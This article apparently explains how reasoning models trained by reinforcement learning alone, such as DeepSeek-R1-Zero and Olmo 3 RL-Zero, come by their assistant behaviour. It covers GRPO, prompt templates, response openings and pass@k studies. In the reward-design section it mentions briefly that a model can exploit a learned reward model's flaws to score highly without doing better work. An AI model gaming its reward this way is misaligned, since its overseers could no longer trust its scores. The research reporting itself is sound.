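# How reasoning models behave as assistants when trained by reinforcement learning alone, without chat tuning

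## Base models, chat tuning and the DeepSeek-R1-Zero recipe

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, often at length, before answering. Most reasoning models that the public uses are also assistants. They reply in the user's language, keep a steady manner and refuse to help with serious harm, and their developers taught them much of this by example. For a smaller group of models, developers skipped the examples. They took a model that had learned only to predict text and applied reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error against a score. The score depended almost entirely on whether the final answer was correct. Researchers call this zero RL. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in January 2025. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, followed in late 2025 with the Olmo 3 RL-Zero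 family, whose training data anyone can inspect.

When a chat assistant explains itself clearly or declines to help with a weapon, the habit could come from its pretraining text, the examples used in chat tuning, or RL, and the finished model gives few clues as to which. Zero RL skips the examples, so any assistant conduct the model still shows must come from the pretraining text, the prompt or the reward.

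### What a base model does with a question

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls a model that has gone through only this phase a "base model". Many different things follow questions in real documents, and nothing in pretraining singles out a question as something to answer.

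A base model sometimes continues a request with more requests. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reports an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. Given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, OpenAI's base model GPT-3 might well write similar requests, such as one to explain climate change to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable continuation if the document is a list of prompts.

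Other base models do answer, but then keep writing. In slides from a 2026 University of Washington course, one is given "What is 2+2?" in a question-and-answer layout. It writes "Four", adds that the number becomes 0 when you differentiate it, and then starts a new heading in Chinese about how fast one would have to move to catch up with light. In a similar example from Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a base model was given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006 and continued into encyclopedia boilerplate about the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had full assistant training, named George W. Bush, added his dates in office and stopped.

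The layout of the prompt changes this behaviour a good deal. The model is still only predicting text, but if the input looks like a transcript of a user talking to a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is what a helpful assistant would have written next. Marks and colleagues describe this as the traditional way to get a rudimentary assistant out of a base model, and mention a 2021 version that put fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. DeepSeek's recipe depends on the same method, with a much shorter prompt.

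### What chat tuning adds

Developers of commercial assistants go further than prompting and train the base model to be an assistant. This later training, called chat tuning, usually has two parts. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses from instruction data, which pairs requests with the responses an assistant should give. In preference training, people or other models compare alternative responses to the same request, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely.

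OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes an early and influential version of chat tuning, which produced the InstructGPT models. Hired labelers wrote demonstrations of good responses and ranked several of the model's outputs. OpenAI trained a reward model, a second network that predicts which output a labeler would prefer, and then used RL to raise the scores it gave the first model's outputs. There were only "a few tens of thousands" of demonstrations, as Leike told Kahn. Even so, labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

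OpenAI reported that the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining, and took this as a sign that it mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out through prompting. If so, training without demonstrations might produce some of the same behavior. OpenAI also warned that a model that follows instructions better may be easier to misuse, and called reliable refusal an open research problem.

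People now expect a chat assistant to follow a few norms. It should keep a consistent persona, speaking as one party to a conversation without drifting into the user's part or the text of a web page. When it shows its reasoning, a person should be able to follow it. It should stay in one language, normally the user's. It should be helpful, including on tasks with no answer key, such as writing a letter or giving advice. It should also refuse to assist with serious harm. Chat tuning can demonstrate or reward all of these behaviors. A score for correct final answers measures only one part of helpfulness, which is answering checkable questions correctly.

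### The recipe, step by step

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. The team deliberately skips supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which would normally come next. They argue that human-written responses are not always the best examples for a model to imitate, because people tend to leave out the steps where they reflect on and check their work.

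Every training question went into a fixed prompt template. The template describes a conversation between a User and an Assistant, in which the user asks a question and the Assistant solves it. The Assistant first thinks the problem through inside a pair of "think" tags, then provides the answer inside a pair of "answer" tags. The question follows this description, under the user's label, and the model starts writing after the Assistant's label. The text between the think tags is the reasoning trace.

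Guo and colleagues limited the template to this structure. They did not ask for reflection or any particular way of solving problems, because they wanted to see what RL would produce without such hints. The template still influences the model's behavior. It describes an Assistant that solves what the user asks, so a helpful solution is already among the likelier continuations before RL begins.

The questions all had answers that a program could check. DeepSeek's pool of reasoning problems contained about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 algorithm problems, 8,000 bug-fixing tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, all in Chinese or English. The team excluded mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

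The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. The accuracy score depended on the final answer. For a maths problem, the model had to put its answer in a specified form, such as inside a box, and a program compared it with the reference answer, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, a compiler ran the model's code against test cases. The format score depended on whether the model had put its thinking between the think tags. Guo and colleagues decided against a trained reward model. They found that in long RL runs a model can learn to exploit a reward model's flaws and score highly without doing better work, and retraining the reward model takes more resources. As a result, the think tags were the only aspect of presentation the reward covered, and tone, clarity and harmfulness went unscored because no simple rule can check them.

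An algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) turned these scores into changes to the model. For each question the model wrote 16 responses. Each training step used 32 questions, which makes 512 responses a step, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or roughly 5.3 million responses in all. GRPO judges each response against the others in its own group. If $r_1, \dots, r_{16}$ are the rewards for the 16 responses to one question, the "advantage" of response $i$ is

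$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well a response ought to do. GRPO uses the group's average for that purpose and saves the expense.

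Suppose 4 of the 16 responses to a maths problem reach the right answer and all 16 use the tags properly. The format reward is then the same for each response, so it cancels when the mean is subtracted. The accuracy rewards are four 1s and twelve 0s, with a mean of 4/16 = 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct response gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

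A correct response gets a larger advantage when correct responses are rare. If only one of 16 is correct, it gets +3.87 and the others get −0.26 each. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the problems have to be neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

GRPO has two more terms that limit the updates. One caps the benefit from changing a response's probability too far in a single update. The other penalizes drift away from a reference model. The DeepSeek team periodically replaced this reference with the latest version of the model in training, so over a long run the penalty keeps the model close to recent versions of itself more than to the base model and the ordinary human prose of its pretraining.

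Suppose one of the four correct responses in the example is an orderly derivation in the language of the question, and another is a series of repetitive fragments that switch between English and Chinese but happen to end with the right number in the right place. Both get an accuracy reward of 1 and an advantage of +1.73. The advantage applies to the whole response, so training makes the fragments and language switches more likely along with the steps that led to the answer. A clear, well-explained response with an error in its last line gets −0.58. This doesn't push the model towards garbled text, because clear responses get the same reward when they are correct. But the model will keep writing clearly only if clarity helps it reach correct answers, or if the base model already writes clearly and training doesn't change that.

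### The result, and DeepSeek's verdict on it

The recipe improved accuracy, the measure the model was trained on. Guo and colleagues tested the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for strong school students, and its score rose from 15.6% at the start of RL to 77.9%. The first version of the paper gave the final figure as 71.0%, and both are cited. Responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although the reward had no term for length. DeepSeek-R1, the assistant that DeepSeek later built using example data and further rounds of RL, scored 79.8% on the same exam, about two points higher.

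R1-Zero fared worse as an assistant. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper lists poor readability and language mixing as the model's main drawbacks, and the team also found it weak at writing and open-domain questions, which the training had not covered. In the R1-Zero outputs that the team reused to prepare examples for R1, the part meant for the user contained only the final answer, which was all that the accuracy reward required. The team therefore had another model write a readable solution from the trace.

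### Later zero-RL models

Results from one very large model at one company are weak evidence about a method, but other groups soon tried it on other models. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran zero RL on ten open base models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek-Math and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each on roughly 8,000 problems from two standard maths collections. Their reward was simpler than DeepSeek's, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and nothing for format. They found that strict format rules penalise exploration in base models that have trouble following instructions, which limits the performance these models eventually reach. They also used simpler prompts for some of the models, because complicated ones made training unstable. Average accuracy over six maths benchmarks rose for all ten models. Llama-3.1-8B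 went from 10.6% to 22.0%, and Mistral-Small-24B from 27.6% to 49.6%.

The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models have only 7 billion parameters, but they are the best documented. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained five variants from one base model: math, code, instruction following, general chat, and a mix of the four. The math variant used 13,300 problems, after the team removed those the base model solved in all eight attempts. Every domain improved in the mixed run, but by less than when trained alone. The general-chat variant departs from the DeepSeek recipe because ordinary conversation has no answer key.

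Ettinger and colleagues also report two side findings that bear on how to interpret any zero-RL result. Plain prompts did much better than templates with think tags, which they attribute to having left most special formatting out of the base model's data. In a control where responses received random rewards, scores stayed flat or fell. If the model had already memorised the test problems, random rewards might well have been enough to bring out the answers, so the control supports the view that the gains in the real runs came from the reward.

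The Allen Institute deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the Olmo 3 base model's mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data. Olmo 3 models trained from this base by RL alone have therefore seen instruction data, but only before RL began. The institute also used SFT, preference training and RL to make two chat-tuned models from the same base, Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct, so researchers can compare models with and without chat tuning.

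In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained Ring-2.5-1T-Zero from a base model with a trillion parameters. Like DeepSeek, they rewarded accuracy and format and sampled 16 responses per question. After the first stage of RL, the model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024. In later stages, they fine-tuned the base model on shortened versions of the RL model's correct responses and then resumed RL, so strictly only the first-stage model was trained by RL alone.

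In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested many of the released models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The MATH-500 figures in the table are from their tests, and the other figures are from each model's developers.

| Zero-RL model | Base model | Test | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base (671B) | AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 77.9% |
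| SimpleRL-Zoo, largest of ten | Qwen2.5-32B | Average of six maths tests | 45.9% | 61.9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | MATH-500 | 10.8% | 91.4% |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH-500 | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B-Base | MATH-500 | 65.8% | 76.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math | Olmo 3 Base 7B | MATH-500 | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, first stage | Ling-2.5-1T-Base | AIME 2024 | not given | 89.1% |

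The scores in the "before" column depend on the prompt used. Open-Reasoner-Zero appears to raise Qwen2.5-32B's score by 80 points, from 10.8% to 91.4%, but Zeng and colleagues measured the same base model at 68.6% on the same 500 problems with a different prompt. Kou and colleagues note that the base model scores low under Open-Reasoner-Zero's own template. Much of the gain probably comes from the model learning to respond properly to a particular prompt, and a smaller part, perhaps 20 points, from better mathematics.

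## What a correctness reward changes and what it leaves to the base model

A correctness reward acts only on responses the model writes during training. If the base model almost never writes a certain kind of response, it will rarely appear among the 16 responses that DeepSeek's recipe samples for each question, so training has little chance to strengthen it. Training also doesn't consistently strengthen or weaken habits that do appear but are unrelated to whether the answer is right. So behaviour that the reward never scores should mostly stay as it was after pretraining.

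*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining matters more for RL on language models than for earlier uses of RL. The program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from scratch and found strong moves by exploring. There are far more possible texts than moves in Go, and almost all of those texts are nonsense, so a language model that started from scratch would hardly ever earn a reward. Pretraining solves this by making sensible responses likely. It also narrows the search, because a response that strays far from what pretraining made likely is usually invalid and scores zero.

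### Two tokens account for much of the gain

An experiment from October 2026 gives an idea of how little RL may need to change. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, split each response into an opening $c$, usually its first two tokens, and a continuation $y$, which is everything after that. For a prompt $x$, the probability of the whole response is

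$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, c)$$

The first factor is how likely the model is to produce a given opening, and the second is how likely it is to produce a given continuation after that opening. RL could raise accuracy by changing either one. To study the second alone, the team wrote the opening themselves and let the base model continue, with its weights unchanged.

They chose the opening without using an answer key. For each model, they took the 20 openings it was most likely to write, had it solve each of 30 maths problems 16 times with every opening, and kept the opening whose final answers agreed most often. For Olmo-3-7B, this was a full stop and a blank line, followed by "Okay". (The full stop completes the last sentence of the prompt.) With that opening, the base model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%. The released Olmo RL-Zero maths model scored 75% in the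 same test. For Qwen3-14B, the opening was "Alright" and a comma, which raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, the same score as a version the team had trained with RL.

The match is less close on other tests. The table shows Olmo-3-7B's percentage accuracy on maths tests, from school word problems (GSM8K) to hard competition problems (AIME), and on short programming tasks (HumanEval).

| Test | Base model | Base model with the opening supplied | RL-Zero model |
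|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 |
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 |
| HumanEval | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 |

On AIME 2024, the opening of the response accounts for about half of the gain from RL. The RL-Zero model leads on both AIME sets, though each has only 30 problems, so RL may do more than choose a better opening on problems the base model can't yet solve.

 

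Wang and colleagues then looked for where RL had changed the model. They gave the base model and an RL-trained version the same text and compared their predictions for each next token. The predictions differed most at the first two positions of the response and stayed close after that. In these runs, RL raised the probability of the favoured opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B.

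A swap test on Olmo-3-7B supports the same reading. One model wrote the response up to the first blank line plus two more tokens, and the other model finished it.

| Who wrote the opening | Who wrote the rest | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | RL model | 43.7% |
| RL model | RL model | 75.1% |
| RL model | Base model | 77.7% |

The base model did as well as the RL model when it continued from an opening the RL model had written, while the RL model did hardly better than the base model when it continued from the base model's opening. The team also edited a single weight matrix in the base model so that it wrote the favoured opening on its own, which brought accuracy close to the level they got by supplying the opening.

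Longer responses don't explain the gain. The opening lengthened Olmo-3-7B's responses from an average of 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but some other openings produced responses twice as long as that and scored below the base model with no opening.

The openings that RL teaches can also be specific to the training prompt. After RL, Olmo-3-32B scored 90% on MATH-500 with its training prompt and 54% with a differently worded one. Supplying the opening raised the second score to 92%. The trained model could solve the problems under either prompt, but it had learned to start well under only one. This may partly explain why Open-Reasoner-Zero's base model scored so differently under different prompts.

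The team's own RL runs lasted only 300 steps, with responses of at most 4,096 tokens, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Accuracy levelled off within those 300 steps, but a run as long as R1-Zero's 10,400 steps could also change how a model continues after its opening.

### How "chicken" became a cue for reasoning

The word "okay" has no mathematical content, so its effect must come from somewhere else. Wang and colleagues found that "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training data. A base model trained on thousands of these traces could have learned to follow the word with careful working. To test whether the data caused the effect, they edited the data and retrained the model.

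They started from the last checkpoint before mid-training and trained it on a mix of 10 billion tokens with "okay" replaced by "chicken" throughout. A control run used the original text, with the same checkpoint, document order and random seed. They then made each model begin its responses with a blank line and "Chicken". The control model got 2.4% of MATH-500 right. Asked to factor an algebraic expression, it made up a different problem about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the edited text factored the expression and got 37.2% of the full test right, about the same as the 38.3% it got when its responses began with "Okay". The two runs differed only in the edit, so the edit must have caused the difference. The edited model still used "chicken" for the bird and the food in ordinary sentences.

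These scores are low because the runs used a tenth of the usual mid-training data. With the full 100 billion tokens, accuracy after "Chicken" was 76.9%, compared with 18.2% for the unedited model.

Removing "okay" from the data did not stop it from working as an opening, possibly because it already had some effect before mid-training. The removal did make the model very unlikely to choose the word on its own, as the probability of "okay" after the blank line fell from 0.15 to about 5 in 10 million. To stop the opening from working, the team also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents. A model trained on that mix responded to the "Okay" opening by writing a new question, and its accuracy with that opening fell to 0.2%.

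In SmolLM3-3B, another small open model, similar edits raised accuracy after "Chicken" from 1.1% to 11.7%, even though reasoning traces made up only 0.55% of the training tokens. The team also replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in Olmo's data. Olmo then scored 17% on MATH-500 when told to "Think duck duck goose", up from 6%, and 15% when told to "Think step by step".

The "chicken" edit raised Olmo-3-7B's accuracy from 13.8% to 23.3% when no opening was supplied, and this result remains unexplained. The edited model began more of its responses with a solution, but Wang and colleagues don't claim that this caused the improvement. The result doesn't undermine the main comparison, where the change was far larger and specific to the word.

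The account does not fit Llama-3.1-8B, for which the team found no opening that helped. With the prompt used for Olmo, 94% of its responses contained no answer that a program could extract, and it scored 2% with the best opening. With four worked examples in the prompt, it scored 19%, and every opening they tested lowered that score. Yet zero RL doubled the same model's average maths score in Zeng and colleagues' tests, so RL must have improved it some other way. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 both had reasoning traces in their training data, often with the same first word, and openings may affect such models unusually strongly.

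### Whether RL adds ability that the base model lacked

If two tokens can bring out most of the improvement, the base model already had much of the ability. Yue and colleagues had tested this idea in a different way, by giving base models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in 100 attempts. Its chance of solving it in a single attempt is 1%, but its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is

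$$1 - 0.99^{256} \approx 0.92$$

If RL only makes existing solutions more likely, it should raise pass@1 a good deal and pass@256 very little.

Yue and colleagues ran their maths tests on zero-RL models, including several from *SimpleRL-Zoo*. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On AIME 2024, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems and its RL version solved 19 of those 23. In a separate run on the same base model, 450 steps of GRPO raised pass@1 on held-out competition problems from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Most of the pass@1 gain came in the first 150 steps, before most of the pass@256 loss.

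With hundreds of attempts, a base model might get some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning for the hardest problems that the models had solved. Guessing explains little of the result, because the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and, excluding an ambiguous case, for 5 of 6 on AIME 2024.

A model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts tested, which suggests that examples from a stronger model can supply solutions the base model lacks.

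Later papers dispute the conclusion that RL adds nothing new. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the fall in pass@256 to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. Such training would lower the score whether or not the model had learned anything new. The paper also reports that some problems the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, including on a held-out test. But 256 failures don't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so RL may have made a very rare solution common.

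*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports more dramatic gains from longer training. On programming puzzles and simulation tasks, models almost never succeeded for a long period, then suddenly improved. The paper takes this as evidence that RL can discover new procedures. However, one of the models was already an instruction-tuned assistant, and its performance eventually collapsed when training continued.

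The clearest numerical counterexample comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), on writing formal specifications for programs. Within 256 attempts, the RL model solved 33 problems that its starting model did not, and the reverse was true of only one problem. Here too, RL began from a fine-tuned model.

Sampling more responses per question may help more than training for more steps. *BroRL* (2025) describes a model that had stopped improving after 3,000 RL steps. When training continued with 16 responses per question, the model stagnated and then got worse, but with 512 it improved steadily. This is consistent with RL depending on sampling a good response, since a solution with a probability of 1 in 500 will usually be missing from a group of 16 but will often appear in a group of 512.

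On ordinary maths and physics problems, new abilities seem to account for only a small part of the gain from RL. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released RL models with the models they started from. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit and getting answers right more reliably. Problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting the reverse cases. All 20 starting models had already learned to write long reasoning traces, so this is indirect evidence about zero RL. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested a small base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 29 school maths problems that it got right only after RL. When allowed up to 64 attempts at each problem, the model could solve all 29 without RL.

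RL on maths seems mostly to make existing solutions more reliable, though it is more likely to add new ones on tasks where the starting model rarely succeeds. R1-Zero could be an exception, since its run was 23 times as long as the longest run in Yue and colleagues' step-by-step comparison. But this disagreement is about problem-solving ability, which the reward measures directly. Even if long training creates new mathematical skill, that is no reason to expect it to create tact or caution, which receive no reward.

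### Selected traits and inherited traits

A reward for correct answers can still change traits that it never measures, if those traits go along with correct answers. Wang and colleagues' counts for Olmo-3-7B show how. Of 2,000 responses that the base model wrote without help, 29% began with a full stop and a blank line. Those responses were right 71.6% of the time, compared with 41.5% for all responses. If training kept only the correct responses, the share with this opening would become

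$$0.29 \times \frac{0.716}{0.415} \approx 0.50$$

If the accuracy of each kind of opening stayed the same, a second round would raise the share to about 71% and a third to about 86%. GRPO takes much smaller steps, but in the same direction. A trait spreads through this kind of selection because responses that have it are right more often.

For a trait that has nothing to do with correctness, the fraction in the formula is 1, so on average the trained model inherits the base model's share. In any group of 16 responses, though, the correct ones may happen to be more formal or more cheerful than the rest, and the update will then slightly favour that manner. Over thousands of updates, these chance effects may cancel out or add up to a shift in either direction. DeepSeek's drift penalty does little to reverse such a shift, because its reference model also changes during training.

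Training on a correctness reward changes how long a model's responses are. Yang found that a model trained under a tight length limit learns to fit its working within the limit, because an unfinished response gets no reward, while a generous limit leads to longer working. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, one of the models Yang tested for contrast, began from an ordinary base model that wrote short answers. After RL, the share of its responses that finished within about 2,000 tokens fell from 98% to 65%.

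Selection can also change how a model reasons. Wang and colleagues found first-person words such as "I" and "my" in 65% of responses from the Olmo-3-7B base model and 99% of those from the RL-Zero model. Phrases that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" and "hmm", appeared in 48% and 99%, respectively. The base model reached the same levels when the team supplied the "Okay" opening, so the RL-Zero model probably acquired its conversational voice because RL favoured that opening.

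Much the same training produced a different writing style with a different base model. Qwen3-4B's RL run reinforced responses that open with "To", as in "To determine", and the trained model wrote more like a textbook. Only 7% of its responses used the first person, and almost none contained a change of mind.

It is therefore hard to tell from a trait itself whether RL will select it. "Chicken" had no connection with correct answers until an edit to the training data created one. RL could also select the language a model reasons in, if the base model is more accurate in one language than in another. Even a trait that never comes up in maths problems may change if it depends on the opening of a response and RL makes that opening more common. Wang and colleagues found that a base model's refusals of harmful requests do depend on the opening.

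## Assistant behaviour and persona inherited from pretraining text

If a zero-RL model behaves like an assistant, most of that behaviour probably comes from its base model or from the prompt. Base models differ a great deal in this respect, and some behave much more like chat assistants than the term "base model" suggests.

### Which base models answer a bare question

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 competition maths questions. They compared three prompts: DeepSeek's R1-Zero template, the chat format of Alibaba's Qwen maths models (which adds an instruction to reason step by step), and the question alone. GPT-4o-mini classified each response by whether it tried to answer the question or just continued the text, regardless of the answer's quality.

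Without a template, the Qwen2.5 models answered 100% of the questions. Llama-3.1-8B and the DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1-Zero template than without it. DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero's base model, had the lowest answer rate when given only the question, and Liu and colleagues call it a "nearly pure" base model.

The prompt also strongly affected how many answers were right. The table shows two Qwen models' average percentage accuracy on five maths tests, before any RL.

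| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples, then the question | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1-Zero template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen chat format | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |

Both models scored at least 60% higher when given only the question than when given worked examples as well. The R1-Zero template lowered the larger model's MATH-500 score from 69% to zero. A few lines about a user and an assistant can't have removed the model's mathematical ability, so the template must have disrupted how it responds.

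Alibaba used question-and-answer data from chat models when it pretrained Qwen2.5-Math. Liu and colleagues suspect that it fed in each question and its answer as one continuous text. A model trained that way would continue a bare question with an answer. Alibaba has not published the data, so this is a guess, but it fits the scores. Liu and colleagues describe such base models as already "SFT-like" and advise caution in using them to reproduce R1-Zero.

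That warning applies to much of the literature, because most public attempts to reproduce R1-Zero started from Qwen2.5. When the resulting models answer helpfully and stay on topic, RL may have contributed little to that behaviour. R1-Zero is better evidence of RL's effect, because its base model often failed to answer at all without a template.

### How a mismatched template inflates the gain from RL

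Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by RL under each of the three prompts with each of four question sets, which ranged from 2,000 basic arithmetic problems to 57,000 varied ones. Given a suitable question set, the model reached about 40% average accuracy under every prompt. From the starting scores in the table, that is a gain of about 32 points with the R1-Zero template, 16 with the Qwen chat format and 7 with the question alone. Most of the 32-point gain was accuracy that the model had lost because of the template and recovered in training.

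The mismatch also changed which training questions worked best. Under the R1-Zero template, training on narrow question sets led to a lower final score. Under the Qwen format, training on 8,000 grade-school word problems gave the best result, nearly doubling accuracy on much harder tests. Liu and colleagues infer that easy questions are enough when the prompt suits the model, because RL only has to reinforce reasoning the model can already do. If the prompt is unsuitable, the model has to learn how to respond under it, which takes a broader set of questions.

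The best prompt for a base model depends on its pretraining data, as Ettinger and colleagues also concluded for Olmo 3. A poorly chosen template can make inherited behaviour look like a product of RL, so researchers need to test the base model under several prompts before attributing a zero-RL model's assistant behaviour to RL.

### Where the assistant text comes from

DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, was pretrained on an unknown quantity of assistant responses. According to the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, the pretraining data consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text added on purpose, but some of the crawled pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI models. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model may have learned from those models indirectly.

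This is compatible with the low answer rate that Liu and colleagues measured. The assistant answers were probably a small part of the pretraining text, and without the template to supply context, a maths question could come from an exam paper or a textbook exercise list just as easily as from a chat.

Other developers added such text deliberately. According to its technical report on Qwen2, the generation before Qwen2.5, Alibaba mixed "high-quality multi-task instruction data" into pretraining to improve instruction following, and used earlier Qwen models to write some of the pretraining text. Olmo 3's mid-training mix also includes instruction data. For Olmo 3 RL-Zero, "no instruction data" therefore means none after mid-training, whereas for R1-Zero it means that DeepSeek didn't deliberately add any.

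A model needs more than a few examples of assistant language to use it habitually. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted stock chatbot phrases in two large pretraining collections. The Pile, which predates the spread of assistant transcripts, has no occurrences of "as an AI language model" in 383 billion tokens. Dolma, a later collection, has 0.28 per billion tokens. The instruction data for OLMo 2, the Allen Institute's previous model family, has 2,664 per billion. The totals are closer than the rates, with about 730 occurrences in Dolma's 2.6 trillion tokens and about 1,700 in the much smaller instruction set.

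Models trained on these collections rarely spoke as an AI before fine-tuning. Šekrst sampled 42,500 continuations from Pythia-410M, a small base model trained on the Pile, using prompts about consciousness and inner life. Only 62 contained a first-person statement by an AI, and a manual check found that all 62 were accidental. For the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which was trained on data similar to Dolma, the share was 1.8% at the end of pretraining and 31.1% after supervised fine-tuning.

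Of the 765 statements that the OLMo 2 base model wrote as an AI over the course of pretraining, 74% came in response to a prompt that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. The model had learned how chatbots talk, but it wrote as an AI in only 0.8% of its responses to direct questions. However, these are very small models, and the direct questions used a plain question-and-answer layout with no "Assistant" label. A larger base model inside DeepSeek's template might well speak as an AI more often.

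### The character that the template names

*Persona* is used loosely in this field, but *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. A model can predict a document better if it can infer what sort of person wrote it, so researchers have suggested that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many speakers. The prompt then narrows down which speaker the model imitates. If the label in DeepSeek's template were "Student:" instead of "Assistant:", the same question might get a hesitant answer with a mistake in it.

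DeepSeek's template specifies little about its Assistant except that it thinks before answering. It doesn't specify the character's name, maker or values, or whether it is a machine. The base model has to fill in these details from its pretraining text, where a speaker labelled "Assistant" could be ChatGPT or a human office assistant. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) uses almost the same description, but adds that the user asks "you" to solve a problem. That wording prompts the model slightly more strongly to continue as the character.

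The assistant character of chat-tuned models fades when the chat template is removed. When Šekrst removed it from three tuned versions of OLMo 2, first-person AI statements fell from between 31% and 34% of continuations to between 5% and 7%. Those models had trained on about 650 million tokens of example dialogue. A zero-RL model has had no such examples after pretraining, so its assistant character should depend on the prompt at least as much. Olmo-3-32B's loss of accuracy under a reworded prompt shows how strong dependence on the prompt can be in mathematics.

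However, R1-Zero may have learned to respond in its usual way regardless of the prompt, because it generated over five million training responses under one template and all of that training changed the same set of weights. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of R1-Zero with and without its template on ordinary conversation to test this.

### What chat tuning adds besides style

Before zero RL became popular, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin et al., 2024) compared the next-token predictions of base models and their chat-tuned versions, and found that they differed mainly in stylistic tokens, such as transitional phrases and disclaimers. It also showed that a suitable prompt or a few good examples could make a base model behave much like a tuned one. If style were the only difference, a zero-RL model would be less polished than a chat-tuned model but otherwise similar.

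A later paper, *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), supports part of this. It compared how six base models and their tuned versions judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and whether statements, including some with a negation, were true. For both tasks, simple classifiers could recover the right answer from the internal activations of the base models as well as the tuned ones, so the information was already there before tuning.

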